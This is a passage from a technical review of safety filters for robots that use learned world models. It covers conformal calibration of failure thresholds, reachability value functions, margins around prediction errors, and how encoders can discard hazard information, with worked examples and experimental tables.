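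The final test used a real quadcopter in a room with a table, a ladder and a gate. The controller already avoided obstacles to some extent, but one of the researchers watched 100 simulated flights and judged 52 of them unsafe, for example because the drone flew too low over the table or through the ladder. The researchers chose α = 0.096, so that αβ would be 5%, and flew the drone 30 times, five for each combination of two starting points and three goals. Feldman and colleagues show on their project page that the drone climbed higher over the table, went around the ladder and no longer got stuck near the gate.

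The drone mostly stayed out of the failure set during these flights but sometimes entered it, which the researchers attribute to differences between the simulator and the real drone. They compared the real flights with simulations of the original controller, so the flights do not measure how much safer the real drone became. Thirty flights are also too few to confirm the 5% target, because a true failure rate of 9% would be plausible even if none of them had failed.

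## From a threshold to a safety margin in control

A robot that acts only when its score falls to δ may act too late to prevent the failure. Nakamura and colleagues give the example of a robot that yanks an open bag of sweets upwards by its bottom. The sweets will spill even if the arm then slows down or reorients the bag. But the bag still looks full for a moment, and during that time even a perfectly calibrated threshold on the present image would not trigger an alarm.

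Such a state already belongs to the unsafe set, although it is not yet a failure. The size of this set depends on δ and on what the system can do. A car that can brake has a smaller unsafe set than one that drives at constant speed and can only steer.

### The safety value function

Let V(z) be the safety value of the latent state z, the lowest score still to come if the system does its best, and let f(z, a) be the next latent state that the world model predicts after action a. V then satisfies a Bellman equation, which defines the value of a state through the values of the states that can follow it:

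V(z) = min{ s(z), max over a of V(f(z, a)) }.

Here s(z) is the present score. V(f(z, a)) is the lowest score that will follow if the system takes action a now and acts as well as possible afterwards. The maximum selects the best action a. The outer minimum takes the lower of the present score and the future one, so a later recovery cannot cancel a failure. If the world model predicts several possible next states, the equation uses the average of their values. A state belongs to the unsafe set if V(z) ≤ δ.

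Suppose a robot has to push a glass across a slippery table, and δ is −0.70. After a gentle push, the glass stops at a place with a score of −0.40. After a hard push, it slides towards a forbidden corner for three steps, and the robot can only slow it down. With these (invented) scores, we can calculate the values backwards from the end:

| State | Score s | Value of the best next state | Value V |
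|---|---|---|---|
| Hard push, step 3: glass at rest | −0.75 | −0.75 | −0.75 |
| Hard push, step 2: sliding slowly | −0.65 | −0.75 | −0.75 |
| Hard push, step 1: sliding fast | −0.50 | −0.75 if the robot slows it, −0.95 if not | −0.75 |
| Gentle push: glass at rest | −0.40 | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| Now | −0.30 | −0.40 after a gentle push, −0.75 after a hard one | −0.40 |

One step after a hard push, the score is −0.50, well above the threshold, but the value is −0.75, so that state is already unsafe. The present state is safe because the robot can still push gently.

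The Bellman equation above has more than one solution. For example, any constant below all the scores also satisfies it. Nakamura and colleagues, like Agrawal and colleagues, therefore solve a discounted version,

V(z) = (1 − λ) s(z) + λ min{ s(z), max over a of V(f(z, a)) },

where λ is slightly below 1. If we insert two different candidate functions on the right, the largest gap between them shrinks by at least the factor λ, so they cannot both be solutions. The price is that distant failures count for less. With λ = 0.8, the value one step after the hard push would be −0.684, and the system would wrongly treat that state as safe. With λ = 0.9999, the final setting for the sweeping robot, it is −0.750 to three decimal places.

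For a car described by three numbers, a computer can solve the equation on a grid. The computation required grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, and Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, put the practical limit at about five. Nakamura and colleagues' simulated car has a latent state of 544 numbers, so they approximate V with a neural network. They train it by reinforcement learning inside the world model, so the robot does not have to cause any more real failures. Each imagined run starts from a recorded image and lasts only 25 steps, because longer predictions tend to drift away from the world model's training data.

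### Changing the threshold without retraining

At run time, Agrawal and colleagues' filter predicts the next latent state for the proposed action a and allows the action only if

V(f(z, a); c) > δ.

The value function also takes the failure representation c as an input, so one network can handle many failure images. If the condition does not hold, the robot takes the fallback action, the one that leads to the highest value.

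In the example, the filter blocks the hard push because −0.75 is below −0.70. If the user lowers δ to −0.80, the filter allows the push without any change to the values in the table. Agrawal and colleagues prove that adjusting δ in this way always works if V is the exact solution of the discounted equation.

The obvious way to build a threshold into a value function is to subtract it from the score, so that failures are the states where s(z) − δ is at most zero, and then to solve the equation again. To see what the new solution is, we can insert V − δ on the right-hand side:

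(1 − λ)(s(z) − δ) + λ min{ s(z) − δ, max over a of [V(f(z, a)) − δ] }
= (1 − λ) s(z) + λ min{ s(z), max over a of V(f(z, a)) } − (1 − λ)δ − λδ
= V(z) − δ.

The first step works because subtracting the same number from every option lowers the minimum and the maximum by that number. It lowers an average equally, so the proof also covers world models that predict probabilities. V − δ therefore solves the new equation, and since there is only one solution, it is the new value function. Its unsafe set, where V(z) − δ ≤ 0, is the set where V(z) ≤ δ. The fallback action stays the same because the action with the highest V also has the highest V − δ.

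To change α or ρ, a user only has to recompute δ from the calibration scores. The algebra would also hold for a classifier trained on a single failure, but moving the threshold would be less useful there because the classifier's output is a poor measure of closeness to that failure.

### What the calibration does not cover

The theorem assumes an exact value function, and the calibration covers only the score. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge both points and assume that the learned value function's errors are small. Calibrating that function directly would require labels for the unsafe set, which are harder to obtain than labels for failures. A person can see that the chocolates are in the wrong place but cannot see whether the arm could still have prevented this two seconds earlier.

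Several things can therefore go wrong even with a perfectly calibrated δ. The world model may predict the wrong next state. The scores inside the value function come mostly from predicted latent states, while the calibration scores come from real images. The network may overestimate V, and the fallback policy may do worse than V predicts. Taking the maximum over actions makes overestimates more likely to matter. If ten actions are equally dangerous, the filter selects the one whose danger the network underestimates most.

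With the α of 0.005 in the simulated car test, the score should miss at most 0.5% of failures on average. Yet the safe rate was 92.4%: the fallback policy let the car enter the forbidden disc in 19 of 250 runs, or 7.6%, although failure was avoidable in all of them. This does not contradict the conformal guarantee, because the 0.5% is a share of failure states and the 7.6% is a share of runs. Reading α as the probability of a crash would, however, underestimate the observed rate by a factor of about 15.

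Two further versions received the car's exact position and heading and the exact failure set, so they needed neither a world model nor a calibrated score. The version that accepted any forbidden place still failed in 1.2% of runs, and the one for a single fixed place in 4.0%, so some failures arise from reinforcement learning alone. Most of the others probably come from learning the states and scores from images, although 250 runs are too few to separate the causes precisely.

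### How far the robots stayed away

Agrawal and colleagues ran the same value function with thresholds calibrated for three radii. They also raised each threshold by 0.1 at run time as an additional margin. They write that the car's minimum distance from the forbidden place stayed above ρ plus this 0.1, but their own figures do not support that:

| Radius ρ | Mean minimum distance | ρ + 0.1 m | Raised threshold as a distance | Safe rate |
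|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 m | 0.377 m | 0.4 m | 0.48 m | 90.8% |
| 0.4 m | 0.477 m | 0.5 m | 0.55 m | 88.0% |
| 0.5 m | 0.569 m | 0.6 m | 0.63 m | 92.4% |

All three means exceed ρ but fall 2 to 3 cm short of ρ + 0.1 m. In 8% to 12% of individual runs, however, the car came closer than ρ.

The 0.1 applies to the similarity, not the distance. If the similarity at d metres were exactly the projector's training target, 1 − d²/√2, raising the threshold by 0.1 would move the boundary of the failure set from ρ to √(ρ² + 0.1√2), the value in the fourth column. On average, the car came 6 to 10 cm closer than that. Still, each 0.1 m increase in ρ increased the mean distance by 9 to 10 cm, so the threshold controlled the distance much as intended, with an offset.

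The researchers recorded 30 sweeps in which the real arm pushed objects close to a photographed failure, then replayed the same actions from the same starting positions with the filter on. In less than 2% of cases, the objects were closer to the forbidden arrangement than the threshold allowed. Three filters trained for fixed regions did worse, which is unsurprising because the researchers had to assign each photograph to one of those regions.

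To compare α = 0.1 with α = 0.01, the researchers replayed 15 sweeps in one direction from different starting points. The objects stayed out of the forbidden region with both settings. The published paths clearly show the filter intervening earlier at α = 0.01, but they don't give distances in centimetres, so a user can't determine from them how much space a smaller α adds.

### Margins around predicted positions

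If the hazard is a person whose position the robot can measure, the margin can be a distance around the person's predicted position instead of a threshold on similarity. *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2022) defines the score as the distance between a pedestrian's actual position and the position a neural network predicted. A high score therefore means a bad prediction, not a safe state. With several pedestrians, the score is the largest of their errors.

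The quantile rule turns recorded errors into a radius C that a new error exceeds with probability at most α. In a plan with T steps, the error can exceed its radius at any step, so each step is calibrated at α/T. The probability that at least one error exceeds its radius is then at most T × α/T = α. This method is simple but needs a lot of data, because a finite radius requires at least T/α − 1 recordings, which is 1,199 for 60 steps and α = 0.05.

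The planner keeps the robot at least C plus a chosen safety distance away from each predicted position. If the prediction error is at most C, the robot is at least the safety distance away from the pedestrian's actual position. The robot therefore keeps this distance for all T steps with probability at least 1 − α. This holds only if the planner finds a valid plan at every step and the pedestrians do not change their behaviour because of the robot.

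In a first simulation with three pedestrians and α = 0.05, all predictions stayed within their radii in 498 of 500 test cases, compared with the 475 that the guarantee requires. Part of this extra caution probably comes from dividing α by T, which covers the worst case for how errors at different steps coincide. When the planner replanned the path at every step, with fresh predictions and smaller radii, the objective it minimizes fell from an average of 414 to 367.

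The second simulation put a car at an intersection with four pedestrians. The car violated its safety distance in one of 100 runs, fewer than the five the theorem allows. But the researchers calibrated for 30 steps although each run had 60, used the smallest radius found for each prediction length, and let the planner relax the distance constraint when it could not find a plan. The result shows that the method works well in this simulation, but these practical changes mean it is not a clean test of the theorem.

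Strawn, Ayanian and Lindemann (2023), in *Conformal Predictive Safety Filter for RL Controllers in Dynamic Environments*, trained a safety filter to imitate an existing controller while staying out of the same kind of regions. The filter reduced collisions by 80% with one controller. Because training replaces the distance constraint with a penalty, the trained network can violate the constraint, and the guarantee for the regions does not automatically apply to the filter.

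### Calibrating the value function itself

Lin and Bansal calibrate what Agrawal and colleagues leave uncalibrated. They take a learned value function and its fallback policy, draw N random states from the set that the function classifies as safe, and simulate the policy from each. Each state's score is the lowest safety margin during its run, and the state counts as unsafe if the run ends in failure. This tests the value function and the policy together. It is slightly too strict, because a better policy might have avoided some of the failures.

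If k of the N runs fail, the safe share of the set has the distribution Beta(N − k, k + 1). To get a statement with confidence 1 − γ, the user finds the smallest ε for which

P(at most k failures in N runs with failure probability ε) ≤ γ.

At most a share ε of the set is then unsafe. Lin and Bansal use a γ of 10⁻¹⁶. With a γ this small, a team could test a million candidate thresholds on the same runs, and the chance that any of the statements is wrong would still be at most 10⁻¹⁰.

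They tested this on three simulated cars that must not collide, a system described by nine numbers. In one check, 731 of 3,684,118 runs failed, so with 90% confidence at most 0.021% of the supposedly safe set was unsafe. An earlier version of the method allowed no failures and could certify only 56% of all states, at a safety level of 99.999%. The new version certified 81% at a slightly lower level of 99.974%. They also retrained the value function on the outcomes of simulated runs. For a rocket that had to land while avoiding forbidden zones, this raised the share of states they could certify at 99.99% from 0% to 19%.

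This guarantee limits the share of unsafe states among those the system labels safe, whereas α limits the miss rate, which is the share of failures that the system misses. In Agrawal and colleagues' car test, 2.3% of the states that the filter labeled safe were unsafe, and the filter missed 8.2% of all unsafe states. The first figure is lower because most states in the arena are safe.

The method also needs a trusted simulator that can run millions of times, because nobody can start a real arm from three million random states. A team could run the test inside the world model, but the result would hold only for the table as the world model simulates it.

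Several later methods calibrate the value function in similar ways. *Reachability Barrier Networks* (2025) and *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis* (2025) both use conformal prediction to bound the error of a learned value function. *Reachability Barrier Networks* then subtracts the bound from the function, much like the threshold in the shift theorem, which leaves the function's gradients unchanged. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (Tabbara, 2025) bounds the gap between the learned value and what the learned policy achieves. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) adjusts the switching threshold while the system is running.

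### Margins around errors of the world model

If the hazard is visible only in images and no simulator exists, a team can still measure how wrong the world model's predictions are. After each recorded action, the encoder turns the next image into a latent state, and the difference from the predicted latent state is the error e. Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Pixels to Proofs*, use the score

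r = eᵀ Σ⁻¹ e,

where Σ is a matrix that a second network predicts for each state and action. It describes how large errors usually are in each direction. If errors are typically 0.1 in the first coordinate and 0.01 in the second, the error (0.1, 0.01) scores 1 + 1 = 2, while (0.01, 0.1) scores about 100. The matrix does not have to be accurate, because the quantile rule sets the scale. The result is an ellipsoid around each prediction that should contain the actual next state.

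Their planner calculates how such errors could add up over T steps, given that the robot will correct some of them. This produces a tube around the planned path, and the planner accepts only plans whose tube stays clear of forbidden states. A classifier decides which latent states are forbidden. Its threshold comes from labelled violations only, as in class-conditional calibration.

They calibrate each step at α/T, as Lindemann and colleagues do for pedestrians. Their theorem gives a probability of at least 1 − α that the latent states and actions stay in their tubes for all T steps. It assumes that the errors during control are exchangeable with the calibration errors, that the planner's error sets contain the calibrated ones, and that the controller can handle every error in those sets. The probability does not account for the classifier's mistakes, so a robot could stay in its tube and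 still enter a forbidden state that the classifier missed.

They tested the planner on three simulated tasks with about 35 random starts and goals each. These are the shares of runs without a violation:

| Task | Planner with tubes | Same planner without tubes | Latent safety filter | No safety constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep an arm's joint within a range of angles | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
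| Carry a cube without lifting the gripper above 9 cm | 94% | 31% | 0% | 0% |
| Move a rope around an obstacle | 100% | 69% | 37% | 54% |

The latent safety filter follows the design of Nakamura and colleagues. It worked perfectly in the first task but did no better than using no safety constraint in the other two, which supports the worry about uncalibrated value functions. The planner's own developers ran this comparison, so the filter might do better with more careful tuning. In the rope task, the robot reached the goal less often with the tubes (89% of runs) than with the filter (100%). Each step took between 0.36 and 0.65 seconds to calculate. The researchers also moved a real rope with two arms, but they used the planner without tubes or constraints, so the safety results come only from simulation.

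*Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (Seo and Bajcsy, 2026) puts the calibrated error into the Bellman equation. In its example, a robot slides a fried egg from a spatula onto a plate. The same movement may serve the egg or flip it, depending on how oily the spatula is, which the camera cannot detect. An ordinary value function averages over the outcomes that the world model predicts, so it can rate a movement as safe even if it sometimes flips the egg.

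Their version prepares for the worst plausible outcome:

V(z) = min{ s(z), max over a of min over p in F(z, a) of the average V(z′) when z′ follows p }.

F(z, a) is a set of probability distributions over the next latent state z′. A distribution p belongs to the set if it differs from the world model's prediction by no more than a calibrated radius and mostly produces latent states that resemble the training data. The difference is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they become less alike. The second condition has its own calibrated threshold.

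The score for the radius is the largest difference in a recording between the prediction and the encoder's output for the next image. If a new run is exchangeable with the recordings, all its transitions stay within the radius with a probability of at least 1 − α. Because each recording yields only one score, this guarantee doesn't require the steps within a recording to be independent. It also removes the need to divide α by T. For α = 0.05, calibration needs at least 19 recordings for a run of any length, whereas dividing by T would require at least 1,199 for a run of 60 steps.

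In one test, random disturbances of up to 0.3 m/s along each axis pushed a simulated car off course. The ordinary filter treated 33.7% of unsafe states as safe, and 21.8% of its runs failed. The new filter reduced these figures to 6.6% and 2.1%. Halving the set's calibrated radius made the filter pass 27.1% of unsafe states as safe, and doubling it made the filter block 73.3% of safe ones. On the real robot, the new filter reduced failures to serve the egg properly from 44% to 13%, after calibration on only 50 recordings.

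Seo and Bajcsy do not bound the failure rate. A second network searches for the worst outcome in the set but is not guaranteed to find it, and it cannot find outcomes that the world model never learned. Even a valid conformal set may leave out rare possibilities. *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (2026) points out that a set can contain the next trajectory with the guaranteed probability without being close to the set of everything the system could reach.

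### When similarity implies a distance

Lindemann and colleagues' margin is in metres, while a similarity threshold can be converted to a distance only under additional conditions. For safety, states that are physically close to the failure must always look similar to it. Distant states that also look similar cause only false alarms.

Suppose the car's projected similarity never differs from its target, 1 − d²/√2, by more than an error E. A state with a score above δ has a similarity below −δ, so its target must be below −δ + E. Solving for the distance gives

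d > √(√2 (1 + δ − E)).

The threshold that corresponds to 0.5 m is δ = −0.823. At this threshold, the formula guarantees a distance of 0.5 m if E = 0, 0.42 m if E = 0.05, and 0.33 m if E = 0.1. Above E = 0.177, it guarantees nothing. If we raise δ by 0.1, as Agrawal and colleagues did, the guaranteed distance is still 0.5 m with an error of 0.1. So the extra margin makes more sense as an allowance for errors in the similarity than as 10 cm of additional space. Errors in the value function would use up part of the same allowance.

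If the score depended only on distance, the same reasoning would apply to the future. With an exact, undiscounted value function and a world model that predicts a single correct next state, V would be the score at the robot's closest approach to a known failure under the fallback policy, so V > δ would guarantee a minimum distance from known failures for the rest of the run.

No one has proved a limit on E for a neural network that looks at camera images. Conformal calibration provides a weaker, statistical guarantee. If α = 0.1, at least 90% of states within ρ of the failure score at or below δ. The guarantee does not cover the share of states scoring above δ that are within ρ, which also depends on how much time the robot spends near the failure. With a miss rate of 10% and no false alarms, this share is 1.1% if a tenth of the visited states are within ρ, and 9.1% if half of them are.

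A margin in the score can also imply a distance. If the score changes by at most L per metre, a state whose score exceeds δ by m is at least m/L metres from the failure set. Lindemann and colleagues use the same kind of limit to convert prediction errors into a margin for the planner. For the car's target similarity, L is about 0.9 per metre at distances up to 0.63 m, so a margin of 0.1 corresponds to at least 11 cm. With real images, the score does not reliably stay within such a limit. If the brush moves a centimetre and hides a chocolate from the camera, the score can jump although the chocolates have not moved.

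## Why a valid threshold can refuse too many safe actions

Even a score that contains no information can meet a strict limit on missed failures, as the gripper test with random noise showed. With α = 0.02, such a score makes the filter refuse about 98% of safe actions.

How useful a threshold is depends mainly on the choice of score, as *A Gentle Introduction* points out. Luo and colleagues distinguish two causes of false alarms. The first is a short list of failures, which forces the threshold to be cautious. More calibration data helps in this case. The second is that safe and unsafe situations can have similar scores, which causes false alarms even with unlimited calibration data.

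For example, suppose that the scores of failures and of safe actions follow two bell curves of the same width, with the safe one further to the right. With a very long list of failures, the filter refuses the following shares of safe actions:

| Distance between the two averages, in standard deviations | α = 0.1 | α = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 98% |
| 1 | 61% | 85% |
| 2 | 24% | 52% |
| 3 | 4% | 17% |
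| 4 | 0.3% | 3% |

The guarantee is the same in every row. Calibration only moves the cut-off along the two curves. The distance between the curves depends on what the robot's sensors record, what the encoder keeps of that information, and how well the score uses it.

### A bottle that may be empty

In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy measured how much missing information hurts a safety filter on a real robot. A Franka Research 3 arm tilts an opaque bottle, either filled with rice or empty, over a plate. More than five grains on the plate count as a spill. A policy trained to tip the bottle proposes short sequences of movements. A world model predicts the result of each sequence, and a classifier estimates the probability of a spill at every predicted step. If any of these probabilities reaches a threshold, the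 filter switches to a fallback, such as holding the arm still.

The researchers trained one world model on camera images alone and another on camera images plus readings from a touch sensor on the gripper's finger. Both learned from 650 recordings, half of them with an empty bottle. Before calibration, the camera-only model badly underestimated the risk of spills, giving a spill probability below 0.2 to more than half of the movements that went on to spill rice. The model with touch did so only once.

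They then calibrated both filters on 50 spills with α = 0.12. The score is 1 minus the highest predicted spill probability, so it is low near failure. The threshold is the 45th smallest of the 50 scores, which corresponds to the sixth-lowest spill probability. That probability was 0.24 for the model with touch and 0.02 for the camera-only model, so the camera-only filter blocks any movement with a predicted spill probability of 2% or more.

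Each filter then faced 50 trials with a filled bottle and 50 with an empty one. The table gives the share of trials in which the arm poured:

| Bottle | Camera only | Camera and touch |
|---|---|---|
| Filled | 14% | 14% |
| Empty | 18% | 60% |

Both filters allowed seven spills, close to the six expected at α = 0.12. They differed only in how often they blocked harmless pours. The camera-only filter allowed 18% of pours from the empty bottle and 14% from the filled one, a difference that could easily be chance with 50 trials each. A random score calibrated at the same α would allow about 12% of both. Calibration made an overoptimistic model cautious, but it could not help the model distinguish the bottles. Even the filter with touch blocked 40% of the harmless pours.

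An ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the difference. When the researchers tested 16-step predictions on other recordings, the two models classified 98.2% and 98.5% of outcomes correctly. Most cases were evidently easy for both. When they disagreed, the model with touch was right about three quarters of the time.

### Hazards that are unseen or unpredictable

The camera-only model recognises a spill once it happens. To check this, the researchers estimated how much of the uncertainty about the safety label an observation removes:

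(H(Y) − H(Y | X)) / H(Y).

H(Y) is the entropy of the label, a measure of uncertainty, and H(Y | X) is the uncertainty that remains after seeing the observation X. The ratio is 0 if the observation gives no information about the label and 1 if it determines the label completely. Their estimate, a lower bound, was 0.96 for camera images of the rice task and 0.97 when they added touch. But a camera image taken before the spill does not show whether there is rice in the bottle. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy call this a prediction gap, meaning that the failure is visible once it occurs but the robot cannot reliably anticipate it.

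In an estimation gap, the system cannot tell from its observations whether a failure is already happening. In one experiment, an arm had to lift a pan of wax off a hotplate before the wax exceeded 72°C. Images from an ordinary camera removed only 22% of the uncertainty about overheating, compared with 80% for an infrared camera. Classification accuracy differed much less (87% and 97%), because a classifier can score well by nearly always answering "safe" when overheating is rare. The arm lifted the pan in all 20 trials with a filter that used both cameras, but failed to lift it in 17 of 20 with a filter that used only the ordinary camera.

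The second problem was that the fallback policy itself had learned to leave the pan on the hotplate. A more cautious threshold would not have solved this, because it only makes the filter intervene earlier. In a simulation that shows how this can happen, a vehicle heats up inside a hot zone but looks burnt in the camera image only after it leaves. The camera-only fallback policy learned to stay in the zone, where the vehicle kept overheating but no failure was visible.

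The researchers also trained a third model that received only ordinary images but had to reconstruct the infrared images during training. Its fallback policy was good and lifted the pan in all 20 trials. But the ordinary images held little information about the temperature, so the filter intervened early and inconsistently, at an average infrared wax brightness of 0.52 (standard deviation 0.21), compared with 0.70 (standard deviation 0.07) with an infrared camera as input. Since the limit was 0.75, the third model often lifted a pan that could safely have stayed on the heat for longer.

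### Hazards that the encoder discards

An encoder can also discard information about a hazard that the sensors recorded. If two situations have the same latent state, every classifier, threshold or monitor that works from latent states must treat them alike. Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026), in *Latent Safety Filters*, illustrate this with a simulated cart that balances a pole on a track 4 m long. Their encoder keeps the pole's angle and how fast it changes, but drops the cart's position and speed. Two runs then have identical latent states throughout, although one cart leaves the track after 1.8 seconds and the other leaves at the opposite end after 9 seconds. The world model's predictions are perfect in both runs, so monitoring its errors would not reveal the hazard.

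The harm from such a loss depends on how the hidden quantity behaves. If it settles by itself, safety can differ by only a limited amount between states that share a latent state, and a large enough margin covers the difference. If it can grow without limit and safety keeps falling as it grows, no function of the latent state can guarantee safety. A conformal threshold still exists, because it has to work only on average. But if a safe run and a failing run have the same latent states, the filter must refuse the same actions in both.

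The paper also tests 60 learned encoders for the cart, half trained with an additional loss that made the cart's position easy to recover from the latent state. The true safety margin was 1 at the centre of the track and 0 at either end. The researchers estimated how much this margin could differ between states that the encoder could not distinguish. The median was 0.80 without the additional loss and 0.03 with it. The error of the latent predictions did not indicate which encoders were better. It averaged 0.96 without the additional loss and 1.29 with it.

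The way world models are trained makes this less surprising. In *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models*, Toso, LeCun and colleagues (2026) study a common training objective that rewards accurate prediction of the next latent state and keeps the latent states from all becoming the same. They prove that for some linear systems, an encoder can achieve the best possible value of this objective while discarding every direction in which the system is unstable. To prevent this, they also train the model to reconstruct the actions from the first and last latent states of a sequence. If the reconstruction is exact and the recorded actions are varied enough, the encoder of a linear system must keep everything that the actions can change within the sequence. The actions can't change an obstacle that never moves, so this theorem doesn't guarantee that the encoder keeps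 information about it.

### The overlap of an encoder

Computing how much safety varies between indistinguishable states requires knowing the true state, but a robotics team may have recorded only actions and their outcomes. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz and colleagues therefore propose a measure that needs only these records. Each recorded transition consists of a latent state, an action and a label, which is "hazard" if the action led to a failure that the backup controller could no longer prevent and "safe" otherwise.

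With real images, almost no two transitions have exactly the same latent state and action, so the researchers group similar ones into cells. The overlap is the share of safe transitions whose cell also contains at least one hazard.

Suppose a filter makes one decision per cell and must accept none of the recorded hazards. Let cell j contain aⱼ safe transitions and bⱼ hazards. The filter has to refuse every cell with bⱼ ≥ 1, and with it all the safe transitions in that cell. The share of safe transitions refused is therefore at least

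(sum of aⱼ over the cells with bⱼ ≥ 1) / (sum of aⱼ over all cells),

which is the overlap. A filter that refuses exactly these cells and no others reaches this minimum, so no filter of this kind can do better.

Here is an invented example with three cells:

| Cell | Safe transitions | Hazards |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 0 |
| B | 30 | 1 |
| C | 10 | 19 |

To accept no hazards, the filter has to refuse cells B and C, which contain 40 of the 100 safe transitions, so the overlap is 40%. If the user allows it to miss one of the 20 hazards, it can accept B and refuse only 10% of the safe transitions. The single hazard in B, which might be a labelling mistake, therefore causes three quarters of the refusals of safe transitions. A better encoder might place this hazard in a separate cell with only two of the safe transitions, which would reduce the overlap to 12% without missing any hazards.

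The overlap also depends on the size of the cells. It is 100% if all transitions share one cell and zero if each has its own, so the overlap is only useful for comparing encoders on the same data with cells of similar size.

### Three encoders in a maze

Mootz and colleagues used it to compare three encoders in a simulated U-shaped maze. A planner pushes a ball towards a goal, and a block stands in a different place in each run. The encoders receive small camera images and the ball's position and speed. An action is a series of five pushes, and it counts as a hazard if the ball touches a wall or the block during the pushes or while braking afterwards. When the filter refuses an action, the ball brakes instead.

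The first encoder is the planner's own, part of a world model that the researchers trained without safety labels. A filter can only add a classifier or a projector like the sweeping robot's on top of it. The second encoder comes from a world model that they trained with the safety labels added. The third is a separate encoder, trained on the safety labels alone and used only for the filter. They put the same small classifier on each encoder and calibrated it with α = 0.02 on 598 hazards, one from each recording.

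| | Planner's encoder | World model trained with labels | Separate encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 96–97% | 94–96% | 44–46% |
| Hazards accepted | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Safe actions refused | 30.2% | 31.8% | 16.1% |
| Goals reached by the planner | 39% | 32% | 72% |
| Runs stopped short of the goal without a contact | 61% | 68% | 22% |

All three filters missed about 2% of hazards, but the one with the separate encoder refused only half as many safe actions. The difference was larger when the planner was in control. The filter checks every action on the way to the goal, so a refusal rate of 30% is a bigger problem than it would be for a single action. After a refusal, the ball brakes, and the planner may well propose a similar action from almost the same place.

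Without any filter, the planner also reached 72% of reachable goals, but 37% of all runs ended at a wall and 11% at the block. With the separate encoder, these figures fell to 6% and 1%. The other two filters allowed even fewer wall contacts (at most 1%), but the ball rarely moved under them and so had few chances to hit anything. The comparison was not entirely equal, because in the planner test the separate encoder used a different classifier, trained together with it. That classifier refused 19.4% of the safe recorded actions, so it does not explain the advantage.

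An overlap of 96% can occur with a refusal rate of 30%, because the trained classifier can treat states in the same cell differently and may accept 2% of the hazards. The overlap describes the encoder only coarsely and does not predict a particular filter's refusal rate. Doubling the number of cells also lowered the overlap to about 85% for the planner's encoder and 37% for the separate encoder, which still did clearly better.

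The classifier can also cause a filter to refuse too many safe actions. In a reference test, the same classifier received the full state of the simulation, including the block's exact position. It had all the relevant information but refused 25.9% of safe actions, more than it did with the separate encoder, which had learned to present the information in a form that a small classifier could use. A team whose filter refuses too much should therefore try a better classifier before concluding that the encoder has lost information about the hazard.

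Choosing a larger α also reduces refusals. At α = 0.2, all three filters refused about 4% of safe actions, so the encoder hardly mattered. At α = 0.002, they refused 67%, 64% and 28%. A good encoder therefore helps most when the user wants few misses, which is usually why they have a safety filter.

These results come from one environment and one world model. The researchers trained each of the two world-model encoders only once, so the experiment does not show how much the results vary between training runs. A separate encoder may have less of an advantage over a world model that keeps obstacles in its latent state.

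### The block that the planner's encoder missed

The filter on the planner's encoder met its overall limit but accepted 15.3% of the hazards caused by the block, which the encoder could not detect. This is the gap between average and group coverage. In the 600 pairs of scenes where moving the block turned a safe action into a hazard, the filter refused the action in both scenes of 484 pairs and accepted it in both scenes of the other 116. Because the encoder could not distinguish the two scenes, the filter raised 484 false alarms and missed 116 failures.

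The overall figure can look good because most hazards did not involve the block. Hazards caused by the block made up at most about 12% of the total (0.018/0.153), a share they would reach only if the filter missed no other hazard. Someone who read the 2% limit as the chance of missing an obstacle would underestimate that chance by a factor of more than seven.

A lower overall miss rate would protect against this. If a tenth of the hazards involve the block, the user needs α = 0.002 to guarantee that the filter misses at most 2% of them. But that setting requires at least 499 recorded hazards, and the filter on the planner's encoder would refuse two thirds of all safe actions. The filter on the separate encoder missed only 2.9% of the block hazards even at α = 0.02.

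Adding the safety labels to the world model's training helped surprisingly little. The resulting filter still accepted 11.6% of the block hazards and judged both scenes correctly in only 10% of the pairs, compared with 86% for the separate encoder. The separate encoder could find the block because the camera images showed it. No encoder could have found the rice in the opaque bottle from camera images, so that robot needed a touch sensor.

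## When calibration data do not match use

All three filters in the maze missed about 2% of hazards, as intended, because the calibration and test hazards came from the same kind of random pushes. A planner does not push at random, and Mootz and colleagues leave extending the guarantee to its actions for future work. The rank argument assumes exchangeability, meaning that a new failure behaves like one more draw from the process that produced the calibration failures. Robots can violate this assumption in several ways, and collecting data differently can prevent only some of them.

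### Pairs that share an image

Agrawal and colleagues formed their calibration pairs from a pool of images, so one image can appear in many pairs. In use, the user's photograph and the robot's current view are both new, so the new pair shares no image with any calibration pair. Swapping the new pair with a calibration pair changes the joint distribution, so the pairs are not exchangeable.

Suppose a team photographs six arrangements of chocolates that all count as the same failure. The six images form 15 pairs, and each image belongs to five of them. If one photograph has a reflection that makes it look unlike the others, a third of the pairs score poorly, although only one image in six is unusual. With n images of the same failure, one odd image affects 2/n of the pairs.

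The opposite case is more dangerous, because a small pool may contain no odd images. Suppose each photograph has a 13.4% chance of containing a reflection, and a pair scores −0.5 if either photograph has one and −0.9 otherwise. For α = 0.1 and 15 pairs, δ is the highest calibration score. If the 15 pairs come from six photographs, the chance that none has a reflection is 0.866⁶ ≈ 42%. In that case δ is −0.9, and any new pair with a reflection is missed. A new pair has a 25% chance of containing a reflection, so the overall miss rate is 0.42 × 0.25, or about 10.5%, which exceeds the guaranteed 10%. If the 15 pairs had come from 30 different photographs, at least one would almost certainly have had a reflection, and the miss rate would have been only 0.3%.

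The pools for the simulated car and the real arm held 3,000 and 4,000 images, so luck of this kind probably mattered much less there. But the number of pairs still overstates the precision. If all images belong to about equally many similar pairs, eight odd images among the 3,000 would use up the whole allowance for misses at α = 0.005 (8 × 2/3,000 ≈ 0.53%). Images from the same recording also tend to be odd together. If 4,000 images came from 100 recordings, a badly placed lamp in one recording would affect about 2% of all pairs.

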